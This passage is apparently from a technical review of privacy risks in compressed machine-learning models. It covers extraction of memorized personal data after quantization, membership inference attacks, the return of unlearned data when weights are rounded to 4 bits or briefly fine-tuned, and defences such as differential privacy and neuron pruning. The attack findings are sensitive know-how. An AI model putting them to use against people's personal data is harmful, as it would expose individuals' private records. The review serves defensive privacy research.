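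Kapelinski and Kreutz say that leakage under Q4_K_M rises quickly with model size, from 4% to 16% to 24%, but the first two figures come from Llama and the last from Qwen. Within Qwen, the figures are 23.0%, 13.7% and 24.0%, a dip like the one in Sasi's results. It is therefore still unclear how size affects extraction after quantization, particularly because the two largest models had only one run each.

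### Why AWQ leaks less

At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score and, in greedy generation, picks the highest. Suppose a model is reproducing a reference number from its training data, and the correct next token scores 5.0 while the runner-up scores 4.2. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.4, the runner-up is ahead by 0.1 and the model gets the number wrong. Rounding is most likely to cause such errors where the top token has only a small lead.

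Kapelinski and Kreutz measured how often quantization changed the chosen token in the 1-billion-weight Llama:

| Position in the text | Original's average confidence | Changed by Q4_K_M | Changed by AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reference number | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Fixed wording of the planted emails | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Unseen Enron emails | 55% | 17% | 30% |

The fixed wording could still be extracted after compression because the model assigned it a probability close to 1. Compression disrupted the random numbers much more easily, and a single wrong token made an extraction fail.

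To explain why AWQ does more damage than Q4_K_M, Kapelinski and Kreutz propose that calibration pushes rounding errors into channels that the sample text rarely uses but rare strings depend on. However, when they calibrated AWQ only on the planted emails, so that the sample text did use those channels, the model still output none of the numbers, which counts against their explanation.

A simpler explanation is that AWQ disturbed this model more in general. It changed 1.6 times as many tokens as Q4_K_M at the reference numbers, but 1.8 times as many in ordinary unseen emails. It also raised perplexity on Enron emails by 12.3%, compared with 4.7% for Q4_K_M. This may be partly because AWQ used fewer bits, about 4.25 per weight against 4.7 once the scaling information is included.

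Leakage probably depends on more than the number of bits per weight. When Kapelinski and Kreutz set AWQ to about 5.0 bits per weight, the compressed model leaked 4 of 100 numbers. They estimate that a llama.cpp format of that size would leak 12 to 15. General damage to the model doesn't seem to fully explain the difference either, because AWQ raised the 7-billion-weight model's perplexity by only 0.2%, yet the model still leaked much less than with Q4_K_M. Each comparison comes from a single run, and the researchers did not measure Q4_K_M's perplexity on the larger model.

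For the 3-billion-weight Llama, AWQ changed 90% of the tokens in the fixed wording, although the original model was almost certain of them. This result is unexplained, and Kapelinski and Kreutz acknowledge that it limits how far their explanation applies.

The size of the top token's lead may help explain why Sasi found more surviving text in a 1-billion-weight model. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that this lead was about four times as large on memorized passages as on other text. Passages learned in the original training may therefore withstand rounding better than random numbers learned in a short fine-tuning.

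### Smaller updates and real personal details

The choice of quantizer made no difference when fine-tuning changed the weights less. Kapelinski and Kreutz repeated the test with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Before quantization, the three models leaked 23% to 28% of the planted numbers. After the matrices were merged into the weights and the result was quantized, the models leaked none under either Q4_K_M or AWQ. The changes were apparently too small to survive 4-bit rounding, which can also restore data that machine unlearning had removed. With a learning rate ten times higher, one model leaked 25% under Q4_K_M and 7% under AWQ.

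These results don't cover a phone model that keeps its add-on tables separate and at higher precision, because those tables would escape the rounding.

The planted emails were also an extreme case. Copies of them made up 3,575 of the 6,575 training records. For a more realistic test, Kapelinski and Kreutz looked for real email addresses, phone numbers and similar details that appeared at most three times in the training emails. They compared them with details from unseen emails, which the model could only guess or know from elsewhere. The 7-billion-weight Qwen reproduced this many out of 100:

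| Version | Details from training emails | Details from unseen emails |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 |
| Q4_K_M | 5 | 4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 3 |

Both 4-bit versions did barely better on the training emails than on unseen ones. Even the original model's gap of 5 could be due to chance with samples this small. So AWQ's clear advantage on planted records did not appear on real details that the model had rarely seen.

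Calibrated quantizers do not always reduce disclosure. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, used 400 Enron prompts to test two standard models that they had not fine-tuned on the emails. These are the rates of full disclosure:

| Version | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.0% | 3.5% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 12.5% | 5.25% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 11.0% | 3.0% |

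GPTQ lowered disclosure in both models. AWQ raised it, but by only six or seven prompts, which may be chance. Neither method gave the near-total protection seen in the test with planted emails. Refusals also complicate the comparison. The original Llama refused 64% of the prompts and the AWQ version 60%, so disclosure can change without any change in what the model has memorized.

### When membership tests give a different answer

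Kapelinski and Kreutz also ran membership attacks on the 1-billion-weight Llama. One attack scores a text by the 20% of its tokens that the model finds least likely, on the theory that a text from the training data should contain few surprises. Its AUC depended heavily on which non-members the researchers used:

| Non-members | Original | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text unlike the training data | 1.00 | 0.97 |
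| Unseen Enron emails | 0.83 | 0.22 |

AWQ hardly reduced leakage as measured on the synthetic text, although it had cut extraction to zero. On the Enron emails, it lowered the attack's score to 0.22, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A score this low does not by itself show that the model is safe, because an attacker who reversed every answer would score 0.78.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of membership, because the members all contained random numbers and the non-members were other kinds of text. The attack could partly have been detecting the kind of text. A fairer set of non-members would use the same email template with random numbers the model had never seen.

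LiRA found no members in the original model at a 1% false positive rate when the non-members were Enron emails. This was a weak version of the attack because Kapelinski and Kreutz used only one shadow model. Still, the same model reproduced more than a quarter of the planted reference numbers when prompted, and a developer who relied on that membership test would have missed this leak.

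## Experiments in which quantization brings back deleted data

Rounding a language model to 4 bits can bring back text that its developer had tried to delete. In the first experiments to show this, some 4-bit models reproduced nearly as much of the deleted text as if nobody had deleted it. Later results vary widely, and in some tests rounding did not undo the deletion at all. Unlike the extraction tests already described, these experiments start with a model that seems to have lost the data.

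### Why developers unlearn instead of retraining

The GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people the right to request deletion of their personal data. Whether such a request applies to a trained model depends partly on whether the model's weights count as personal data. If the request does apply, the surest response is to train a new model without the records. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) explains that retraining gives the desired behaviour by definition but takes too much computation for modern language models. Machine unlearning instead alters the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those records.

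The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the text to be deleted. Negative preference optimization (NPO) works similarly, but makes smaller changes once the text has become much less likely than under the original model. Both can badly damage the model, so developers usually add a safeguard. They may continue ordinary training on data the model should keep, or use prediction matching, which penalizes the model when its predictions on that data move away from the original's.

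Many of the tests use MUSE, a benchmark with two collections. In News, the model must lose some BBC articles and keep others. In Books, it must lose the text of the Harry Potter novels but keep facts from a fan encyclopedia about them. Researchers measure four things:

- how closely the model's continuation of a deleted passage matches the real one;
- how well it answers questions about the deleted text;
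- whether a membership attack can still tell that the text was in the training data;
- how well it answers questions about the material it should keep.

The first, second and fourth scores run from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the correct text. The first two should match the scores of a model retrained without the deleted data. Those scores are above zero because some overlap happens by chance and some answers can be learned from other data. A model that avoids a passage more than a retrained model would can also reveal that the passage was in its training data.

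### How rounding undoes a deletion

Take the weight of 0.300 from the opening section, in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, and suppose unlearning moves it to 0.290:

| Precision | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.300 | 0.290 |
| 8-bit | 0.298 | 0.290 |
| 4-bit | 0.267 | 0.267 |

Unlearning can change a weight by an amount that survives 8-bit quantization but is lost at 4 bits. If this happens to nearly every weight, the 4-bit unlearned model is almost the same as a 4-bit copy of the original, including the deleted text.

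Unlearning usually changes weights by much less than 0.010. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model before and after unlearning. The average change was 0.00003, the largest was 0.0165, and 83% of weights did not change. The 4-bit quantization step was 0.268, and more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning. That step is unusually wide, and formats that set a separate step for each small block of weights would preserve more of the changes.

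The changes are small because developers want to keep the model useful. Unlearning benchmarks typically use learning rates, which set the size of each correction, of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The safeguards hold the weights back further. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate the limit. If unlearning may raise the model's loss on the data to be kept by at most ε, and spreads its changes evenly over n weights, each weight can move by about

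√(2ε / (n × F))

where F is the average sensitivity of that loss to a weight. With ε = 0.02, F = 1 and 8 billion weights, the result is 0.0000022. The narrowest gap between allowed values in NF4, a common 4-bit format, was about 380 times as wide. To cross it within the same limit, unlearning would have to confine itself to fewer than about 57,000 weights.

However, rounding does not always erase small changes. If a weight moves from 0.201 to 0.199, it crosses a rounding boundary, and its rounded value drops from 0.267 to 0.133. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.010 makes about 7.5% of them jump by a full step of 0.133, so the average change is still 0.010. The deletion then survives if these jumps affect the model's output in roughly the same way as the original changes.

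This may explain a result from Sadhu and colleagues that the simple account does not predict. They tested whether an 8-billion-weight Llama model could still answer questions about dangerous biology. NPO cut its score from 76.3% to 44.3%, and rounding to 4 bits lowered it slightly further, to 42.3%. General knowledge had fallen only from 60.3% to 56.3%, so the model still worked. Yet they report that every existing method they tested made changes 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap, so the size of the changes alone is a poor guide to whether deleted material will return.

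### The first demonstration

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, were the first to demonstrate the problem systematically. They applied six unlearning methods to models trained on the MUSE collections, then rounded each weight to the nearest allowed value. These are some of the results for Books:

| Version | Deleted text, full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | Kept facts, full precision | 4-bit |
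|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction matching | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
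| NPO, prediction matching | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

At full precision, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, averaged across both collections and the four methods with a safeguard. After 4-bit quantization, the average rose to 83%.

The second figure uses a different baseline from the first. In Zhang and colleagues' example, gradient ascent with prediction matching, retention rises from 13% to 89%. The 89% is 75.6 divided by 85.3, the score of the 4-bit original. Divided by the full-precision original's 99.8, it would be 76%. If the full-precision original is the baseline throughout, the published text and question scores give an average retention of about 23% before quantization and 62% after, which is still a very large increase. In three of the four cases on Books, the 4-bit unlearned model also reproduced far more of the novels than the retrained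 model did. The exception, gradient ascent with continued training, scored only about 4 points more.

The last column is good evidence for the rounding explanation. Unlearning had lowered the score for facts the model should have kept, in two cases by about half. At 4 bits, all four unlearned models scored within 3 points of the original model's 50.5, so rounding had undone this damage as well as the deletion. On News, the membership measure also returned almost exactly to the original's value for all four.

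Gradient ascent without a safeguard destroyed the model's ability to answer, so there was nothing for rounding to restore. The model scored 0 on the deleted text at every precision, but it also scored 0 on the facts it should have kept. A developer who checked only the deleted text could end up choosing a useless model.

On News, the more careful quantizers, AWQ and GPTQ, gave nearly the same results as simple rounding. AWQ had a strong effect on planted reference numbers because a single wrong token counted as a failure there. Partial overlap with a news article is much harder to eliminate.

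As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate so that weights would move further, and limited the changes to the parts of the model that most affected the deleted text. For NPO with continued training, the 4-bit score on the novels fell from 66.0 to 0.0, and the score for kept facts fell from 53.2 to 43.2. Other cases went badly, with one model's score on a general trivia test dropping from 6.7 to 0. The method was also very sensitive to its settings.

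### DurableUn: forgetting at both precisions

Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model in *DurableUn*. The main benchmark was TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and the main measure was accuracy on the 400 pairs to be deleted. The abstract gives a recovery of "up to 22" without a unit. The results give recovery as a multiple of the accuracy before quantization, and the largest is 18.9, for GradDiff. Its accuracy rose from 0.8% to 15.1%, so the multiple is large mainly because the starting value was so low. Gradient ascent recovered more in absolute terms, from 2.8% to 26.2%. Three of the seven methods never removed the data, and their accuracy stayed at 58% to 64%.

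These figures come from a simulation. Khan and Sohel loaded a model already stored in 4 bits, unlearned with LoRA at 16 bits, and then simulated 4-bit rounding in the added matrices. In a second test, they merged the matrices into the model and quantized the result with standard software:

| Method | Unlearned | Simulated 4-bit | Merged, 16-bit | Merged, 8-bit | Merged, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
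| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| DurableUn | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4.3% |

Real 4-bit quantization of the merged models did not bring back any deleted data. Khan and Sohel did not report how well these models answered other questions, so general damage to the models may have contributed to the low scores. The main result applies to a product that rounds its added matrices to 4 bits, and a phone that keeps them at higher precision would avoid the problem.

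Their remedy, in the last row, trains the model to give wrong answers both before and after rounding. It minimizes

−L(θ) − α × L(Q(θ)) + λ × K(θ)

where θ is the weights, Q(θ) the rounded weights, L the loss on the data to be deleted and K the loss on the data to be kept. Raising α puts more weight on the rounded model. In all three training runs with α = 3, accuracy on the deleted pairs stayed below 5% at every precision. The cost was almost everything else. Accuracy on the data to be kept was 4.5%, compared with 52% after gradient ascent. Like unguarded gradient ascent in the earlier study, the method resisted rounding by ruining the model. A milder setting, α = 1, kept 32% but left 27.5% of the deleted answers at full precision.

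One run in Khan and Sohel's detailed results met three thresholds that they conclude no tested configuration met together: at most 5% accuracy on deleted data, at least 50% on kept data, and at most 5% on deleted data after rounding. The run used SalUn, which changes only the weights that most influence the deleted data, with its recommended settings, and scored 1.3%, 56.4% and 4.4%. The other two runs with those settings narrowly missed the last threshold, at 5.5% and 5.6%. The trade-off is therefore less strict than they suggest, at least in simulation.

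### Larger changes through low-rank adapters

Another approach makes the changes bigger. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, also unlearned with LoRA, but merged the result into the weights before rounding. LoRA writes the change to a weight table as

(α / r) × B × A

where A and B are small trained matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α (unrelated to the α above) is a multiplier. Restricting the change in this way makes it safer to use a learning rate of 0.0001 or more, and raising α enlarges every change directly. Both should push more weights over a rounding boundary.

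The best result on Books came from gradient ascent with prediction matching. With LoRA, the 4-bit model scored 0.14 on the deleted text, 0 on questions about it and 50.3 on kept facts. When unlearning updated all the weights instead, these scores were 0, 23.6 and 44.1. With NPO and continued training, LoRA raised the 4-bit score for kept facts from 50.2 to 58.1.

These results can't show that LoRA prevents recovery after rounding, although Abitante and colleagues present them that way, because recovery barely occurred without LoRA. When all the weights were updated, the score for deleted text never rose by more than half a point at 4 bits, and usually fell. Zhang and colleagues had seen it jump from 13.0 to 75.6 with the same type of method on the same collection, possibly because the training settings were different. The results do show that LoRA can leave a 4-bit model more useful.

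LoRA did less well on News, where the original model scored 56.9 on the deleted articles. With NPO and a safeguard, updating all the weights cut this score to between 24 and 27 before quantization, while the LoRA versions still scored 36 and 46. With gradient ascent and a safeguard, neither approach brought the score below 46.

LoRA does not guarantee that a change survives, either, as the tests with planted emails showed when the learning rate was low.

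### Margin self-correction

Di Gennaro and colleagues at ETH Zürich designed their method, MASC, for speed and later tested how well it resists rounding. At each position in a deleted passage, MASC compares the model's score for the real next token with its scores for the most likely alternatives. If the real token is too far ahead, it counts as dominant, and training lowers its score and raises theirs. Training skips tokens that are no longer dominant and stops once few dominant ones remain.

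This leads to a simple limit on verbatim reproduction. If the model gives the real token a probability of at most ρ at a share 1 − a of the T positions in a passage, the probability of generating the whole passage is at most

ρ^((1 − a) × T)

with the exponent rounded up. For 32 tokens, ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.25, this is 0.5²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. The limit applies only to the model on which the condition was checked, so after rounding a developer would have to check it again.

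Di Gennaro and colleagues rounded MASC and six other methods to 4 bits. The table gives selected scores before and after rounding:

| Version | Books, deleted text | Books, questions | News, deleted text | News, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 → 94.0 | 47.1 → 38.1 | 57.3 → 46.4 | 66.5 → 54.3 |
| Retrained | 14.5 → 14.0 | 30.3 → 24.4 | 20.3 → 20.1 | 32.6 → 35.4 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 → 71.3 | 0.0 → 34.0 | 8.0 → 37.6 | 45.8 → 48.8 |
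| NPO, prediction matching | 0.0 → 49.2 | 23.3 → 36.0 | 6.3 → 39.4 | 51.8 → 52.2 |
| RMU | 11.1 → 8.4 | 22.4 → 11.2 | 27.2 → 21.8 | 47.8 → 36.8 |
| MASC | 0.9 → 0.9 | 30.9 → 25.5 | 1.1 → 5.8 | 19.4 → 28.8 |

SimNPO, a variant of NPO, is the clearest example in the 2026 studies of quantization bringing back deleted data. Its Books model seemed to have lost the novels completely, but scored 71.3 on them after quantization to 4 bits. MASC's result on Books is the most encouraging. Its answers to questions about the novels were about as good as the retrained model's at both precisions, and it kept most of the related facts, scoring 65.3 compared with the original model's 69.1. It also took 65 seconds on one data-centre chip, while SimNPO took 2,648.

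On News, MASC scored 23.1 on facts the model was meant to keep, less than half the original model's 54.9, and some of the deleted material returned at 4 bits. Di Gennaro and colleagues did not report this score after rounding for either collection. They also did not isolate why MASC's deletions withstand rounding. MASC trains through LoRA, so larger, more concentrated changes may be responsible, or the margins themselves may help. Deletions made with RMU, an older method that alters the model's internal values for deleted text, also withstood 4-bit rounding.

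### Whether 8 bits are safe

In the first demonstration, 8-bit models behaved much like full-precision ones, as expected from their finer grid. But in a later experiment by Khan and Sohel, quantizing the merged model to 8 bits after deletion by gradient ascent raised its accuracy on deleted answers from 7.0% to 11.0%. They still call 8-bit storage harmless because every model scored exactly 0 in their 8-bit simulation, including models that had never lost the data and answered about 60% of the questions before rounding. The simulation had probably broken these models, so its results are not evidence that 8-bit storage is safe.

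In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) found that deleted data partially returned at 8 bits with several deletion methods on a 1-billion-weight Llama model. On a 0-to-10 scale for reproducing deleted answers, the original model scored 5.8. After deletion using NPO with continued training, the model scored 2.1 at full precision, 3.1 at 8 bits and 3.7 at 4 bits. Their own method changes only the layers that strongly affect the deleted data and barely affect the rest. Its scores were lower but also rose, from 1.2 to 2.0 and then 2.4. They do not claim that it guarantees erasure.

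### The information was still in the weights

A deleted passage that reappears at 4 bits must still have been in the full-precision weights in some form, by the data-processing argument. Unlearning had stopped the model from producing the passage in the tests, and rounding the weights made the model produce it again.

Further training can also expose deleted data. Khan and Sohel took the model whose accuracy on the deleted answers had fallen to 2.8% after gradient ascent and trained it for 50 steps on 200 general instructions unrelated to the deleted data. Its accuracy on those answers rose to 43.6%, compared with 26.2% after simulated rounding.

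Some unlearning methods leave the data in the weights by design. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes one that redirects the model's internal values while it runs, without changing any weights. Rounding therefore has no weight changes to erase, and the results at 4 and 8 bits were nearly the same in five of six settings. This could work for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but a phone owner who can alter the software could switch the redirection off.

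### Checking a deletion before release

A developer who promises deletion should test the exact file they ship, with the same bit width, quantizer and treatment of added matrices. Khan and Sohel found that the same unlearned models leaked when the added matrices were handled one way but not the other. The test should also cover the material the model was meant to keep, because a ruined model could pass a test of deletion alone.

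When resources allow, the best comparison is a smaller model of the same type, retrained without the deleted data and quantized in the same way. Several training runs are also needed because results can vary with the random starting point. In three runs with otherwise identical settings, SalUn's accuracy on deleted data after simulated rounding was 5.1%, 14.7% and 10.2%.

If outsiders can obtain the full-precision weights, the developer needs to test the model in the common 8-bit and 4-bit formats as well as the precision it ships in. Anyone with the weights can round them to 4 bits with a one-line software setting, without the deleted data or any further training. If the company releases only a 4-bit file, the information left in the full-precision copy is less exposed, but the company may round that copy differently for the next release.

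The deleted records must also stay out of every later step. If they remain in the calibration set or in the data for quantization-aware training (QAT), compression can put back information that even a model retrained without them would not contain.

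## Trials that combine compression with privacy protection

Training with differential privacy (DP) reduced the success of membership attacks on 4-bit image classifiers to the level of guessing, but it lowered the classifiers' accuracy more than the other defences in the same trial. Defences that lowered accuracy less came close to DP on average attack accuracy, but an average can hide how exposed some people are. Other projects removed the neurons that leaked the most, hid part of a network in secure hardware, or trained a small network on a larger one's outputs. Of these protections, only DP also limits attacks not yet invented.

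### How DP training works

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of records, which is a list of corrections with one entry per weight. DP-SGD changes this step so that no single record can have much influence:

1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for each record.
2. Measure the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the length exceeds a limit C, shrink the gradient to length C.
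3. Add the gradients together.
4. Add random noise to every entry, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.

Suppose C and σ are both 1, a typical record's gradient has length 0.5, and an unusual record's has length 20. Clipping doesn't change the typical gradient but shrinks the unusual one to 1, so the unusual record's influence falls from 40 times the typical record's to twice. The noise, which has a typical size of 1 in any given direction, can obscure one record's contribution but not a pattern shared by 256 records, whose gradients can add up to a length of more than 100.

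The privacy loss grows with every step. As a rough rule, the σ needed for a given guarantee is proportional to

q × √(T × log(1/δ)) / ε

where q is the share of the records in each batch and T is the number of steps. Fine-tuning after pruning adds to T. If a network trains for 100 passes through the data and repeated pruning adds 105 more, σ has to rise by about 43% at every step to keep the same ε.

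DP-SGD also adds noise to every weight, while C limits the length of the whole correction. A network with 100 times as many weights therefore receives about 10 times as much total noise. This may be why Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026) found in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* that DP reduced accuracy more in larger networks. On one collection of time series, accuracy fell by up to 35% for AlexNet and by less than 18% for the much smaller LeNet. The protected networks ran about as fast as unprotected ones because DP adds work only during training.

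### Applying DP when the model is later compressed

Rounding a DP-trained model without using private data leaves its privacy guarantee intact. The guarantee does not automatically cover steps that use the private records again, and Fu and colleagues had to deal with several of these. For post-training quantization (PTQ), they trained a full-precision network with DP-SGD and then quantized it. If the calibration images for AdaRound came from the private training set, the stated ε does not cover what the rounding reveals about them.

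For HAWQ, which quantizes during training, Fu and colleagues started from the DP-trained network, identified the layers most sensitive to rounding, and continued training with DP-SGD. They report computing the sensitivities using only the DP-protected network. This protects the records used to train that network, but not any private records used to measure the sensitivities. They also do not say whether ε = 1 covers both rounds of training. If each round used ε = 1 on the same records, the simple addition rule gives a total of ε = 2.

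Public calibration data avoids this problem. An engineer who has only private data could make the calibration itself private. The largest activation in a layer is hard to protect because a single record determines it, but an average is easier to protect. If the engineer caps each of 1,024 records' values at 10, changing one record moves the average by less than 0.01, so a little noise is enough to hide the change.

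### Defences on quantized networks

Fu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 to compare differential privacy with two defences that have no formal guarantee, dropout and adversarial regularization. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which makes individual records harder to memorize. Adversarial regularization trains a membership attack alongside the network and penalizes the network when the attack succeeds.

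The table shows the accuracy of C-MIA, which uses the probability of the correct label.

| Defence | Full precision | PQ, 4-bit | AdaRound, 4-bit | HAWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| Dropout, 15% | 55.6% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 52.4% |
| Dropout, 20% | 51.2% | 50.5% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial regularization | 53.3% | 51.2% | 51.7% | 51.3% |
| DP, ε = 5 | 51.2% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
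| DP, ε = 1 | 50.3% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A white-box attack using the last layer's gradient followed the same pattern. Its accuracy on the full-precision network fell from 87.7% without a defence to between 50.1% and 53.2% with one.

In Fu and colleagues' results, each of these defences removed at least 90% of the attack's advantage over guessing on the 4-bit PQ network. Quantization added little once a defence was in place, lowering C-MIA's accuracy by at most about three points. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the defences provide only limited additional protection on quantized networks.

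### Why the case for light dropout is weak

Fu and colleagues recommend 15% dropout because it kept the highest accuracy of all the defences, while attacks did only slightly better against it. Differential privacy reduced accuracy the most. They plot these losses without giving numbers, and they measured accuracy on the training images, as in their other experiments.

Accuracy on the training images is an especially misleading measure for a defence, because a network that stops memorizing those images will score lower on them even if it works just as well for its users. The defences could therefore rank differently if Fu and colleagues measured accuracy on new images.

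Average attack accuracy doesn't support the choice of dropout either, because a few people can be badly exposed even when the average is low. C-MIA is especially poor at finding them, since even without a defence it did worse than guessing at a 1% false positive rate. The white-box attack would have been a much better test, but Fu and colleagues report only its average accuracy on the defended networks. They did not run RMIA, their strongest black-box attack at low error rates, on those networks.

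The size of dropout's effect also needs explaining, because Yuan and Zhang note that in many cases the risk stays high after defences of this kind. Dropout may have nearly eliminated overfitting in this network. Alternatively, the attacker's shadow models may have had no dropout and so imitated the defended network poorly. Fu and colleagues do not describe an attacker who copied the defence.

DP with ε = 1 does not depend on how good the attack was. It limits the average accuracy of any attack to

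e^ε / (1 + e^ε) ≈ 73%

if δ is negligible. With ε = 5, this limit rises to 99.3%, and an attack could identify up to 15% of members at 0.1% FPR. The near-chance results at ε = 5 are therefore mostly a finding about these particular attacks, not a consequence of the guarantee.

### DP against attacks on two versions

In *CompLeak*, Li and colleagues tested DP-SGD against their pair attack, which compares a compressed network with the original. They used a ResNet-18 trained on Mini-ImageNet, with 70% of its weights pruned. The last two columns give the share of members found at 0.1% FPR.

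| Noise σ | ε | Pair attack, accuracy | Pair attack, members found | Best attack on one version, members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | – | 86.5% | 40.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 707 | 73.4% | 13.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 71.6% | 10.2% | 0.7% |

The pair attack's success rate fell by about three quarters at the strict error rate, but it still found more than ten times as many training-set members as attacks on a single version. Li and colleagues conclude that compression causes additional leakage even with differential privacy.

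This trial tested very weak differential privacy. With ε = 33, e^ε is more than 200 trillion, so the guarantee places no practical limit on an attacker. Li and colleagues chose low noise to preserve accuracy. Most of the improvement came with the smaller amount of noise, so clipping may account for much of it.

They also do not say whether the fine-tuning after pruning used DP-SGD. If it did not, the pruned network had no differential privacy guarantee, because it was fine-tuned on private records without protection. That fine-tuning is probably why the pair attack works.

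DP can cover this attack if the developer also applies DP to the fine-tuning and adds the two ε values. Li and colleagues did not test a total ε small enough to limit the attack, so the resulting loss of accuracy is unknown.

### Making outputs more alike after pruning

Yuan and Zhang designed a defence for the fine-tuning that follows pruning. It narrows the confidence gap by discouraging the network from being much more confident about some records than others. For each batch, it works like this:

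1. Divide the records into random pairs.
2. Sort each record's class probabilities from highest to lowest.
3. Measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sorted lists in each pair.
4. Add the total, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary loss.

Sorting the probabilities makes it possible to compare pictures of different things. If a network is 90% sure that one picture shows a cat and 90% sure that another shows a ship, the penalty is zero as long as the remaining probabilities match too. If a two-class network gives one record 99% and 1% and another 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.18. If training moves them to 90% and 10%, and 85% and 15%, the divergence falls to 0.01. The penalty doesn't directly change which class the network prefers, and it adds no work on the device because it applies only during fine-tuning.

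The defence that Yuan and Zhang tested cut attack accuracy to around 50% in most settings when attackers did not know about it, with little loss of test accuracy. They also compared it with differential privacy at several noise levels, and found that differential privacy could hardly balance privacy and accuracy.

Those attackers used shadow models without the defence, a mismatch that can make an attack fail even if the network still leaks. Yuan and Zhang therefore ran a stronger test, in which the attacker knew the full details of the defence and the pruning and applied both to the shadow models. The defence still lowered attack accuracy compared with undefended pruned networks. It gave the best protection of the methods they tried when pruning removed whole filters. When pruning removed individual weights or channels, it and adversarial regularization were the two best. These results appear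 only in plots, so the remaining risk is hard to quantify, but the 50% figure does not apply to an informed attacker.

For one CIFAR-10 network, Yuan and Zhang found that the defence brought the differences between members and non-members back close to those of the unpruned network. This suggests that the defence can cancel the extra leakage from pruning without removing the leakage already present. They left formal guarantees to future work.

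### Removing the neurons that leak

Ordinary pruning looks for weights that a model can do without. JEPA-Prune, the method introduced in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, looks for neurons that respond to personal details. It is for an organization that has already fine-tuned a language model on private records:

1. Fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same records, with made-up values or masks in place of the personal details. This copy serves as a reference.
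2. Find training records for which the private model can pick out a hidden name from a list of candidates and the original base model cannot.
3. For each of these records, measure how far the private model's internal representation is from the reference model's representation of the same text with placeholders instead of names.
4. Estimate how much each neuron adds to that distance when the private model reads the real record (c₁) and when it reads the placeholder version (c₂).
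5. Score each neuron, and set to zero those that score highly for the most records.

Apart from a small constant that stabilizes the result, the score is

(c₁ − c₂) / (|c₁| + |c₂|)

A neuron with contributions of 0.06 and 0.02 scores 0.5. A neuron with contributions of 0.60 and 0.56 has the same difference but scores only 0.03, because it responds strongly whether or not a name is present.

The main membership tests used Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on synthetic texts containing personal details. The loss attack uses only the private model's loss, while the reference attack compares that loss with the base model's.

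| Neurons removed | Loss attack, AUC | Reference attack, AUC | Reference attack, members found at 1% FPR | Change in perplexity on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.899 | 0.952 | 44.7% | – |
| 0.8% at random | 0.867 | 0.932 | 31.6% | −1% |
| 3.2% at random | 0.786 | 0.873 | 17.5% | +10% |
| 0.8% by JEPA-Prune | 0.737 | 0.827 | 11.0% | −19% |
| 3.2% by JEPA-Prune | 0.649 | 0.725 | 5.7% | +4% |

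The random removals took as many neurons from each layer as JEPA-Prune did, so JEPA-Prune's advantage must come from which neurons it removed. Even so, the reference attack found members at nearly six times the rate of guessing. In a separate extraction test, removing 1.6% of neurons with JEPA-Prune cut the number of real names recovered from 474 to 59, while it was 489 after random removal.

Perplexity rose much more in some small models. On restaurant and shop reviews, removing 0.8% of neurons from a Llama model with 1 billion weights multiplied its perplexity by 55. On other data, removing 1.6% of neurons from a Llama model with 8 billion weights raised its perplexity by only 11% to 15%. This pattern is awkward for phones, which mostly need small models, although the Gemma model is small too.

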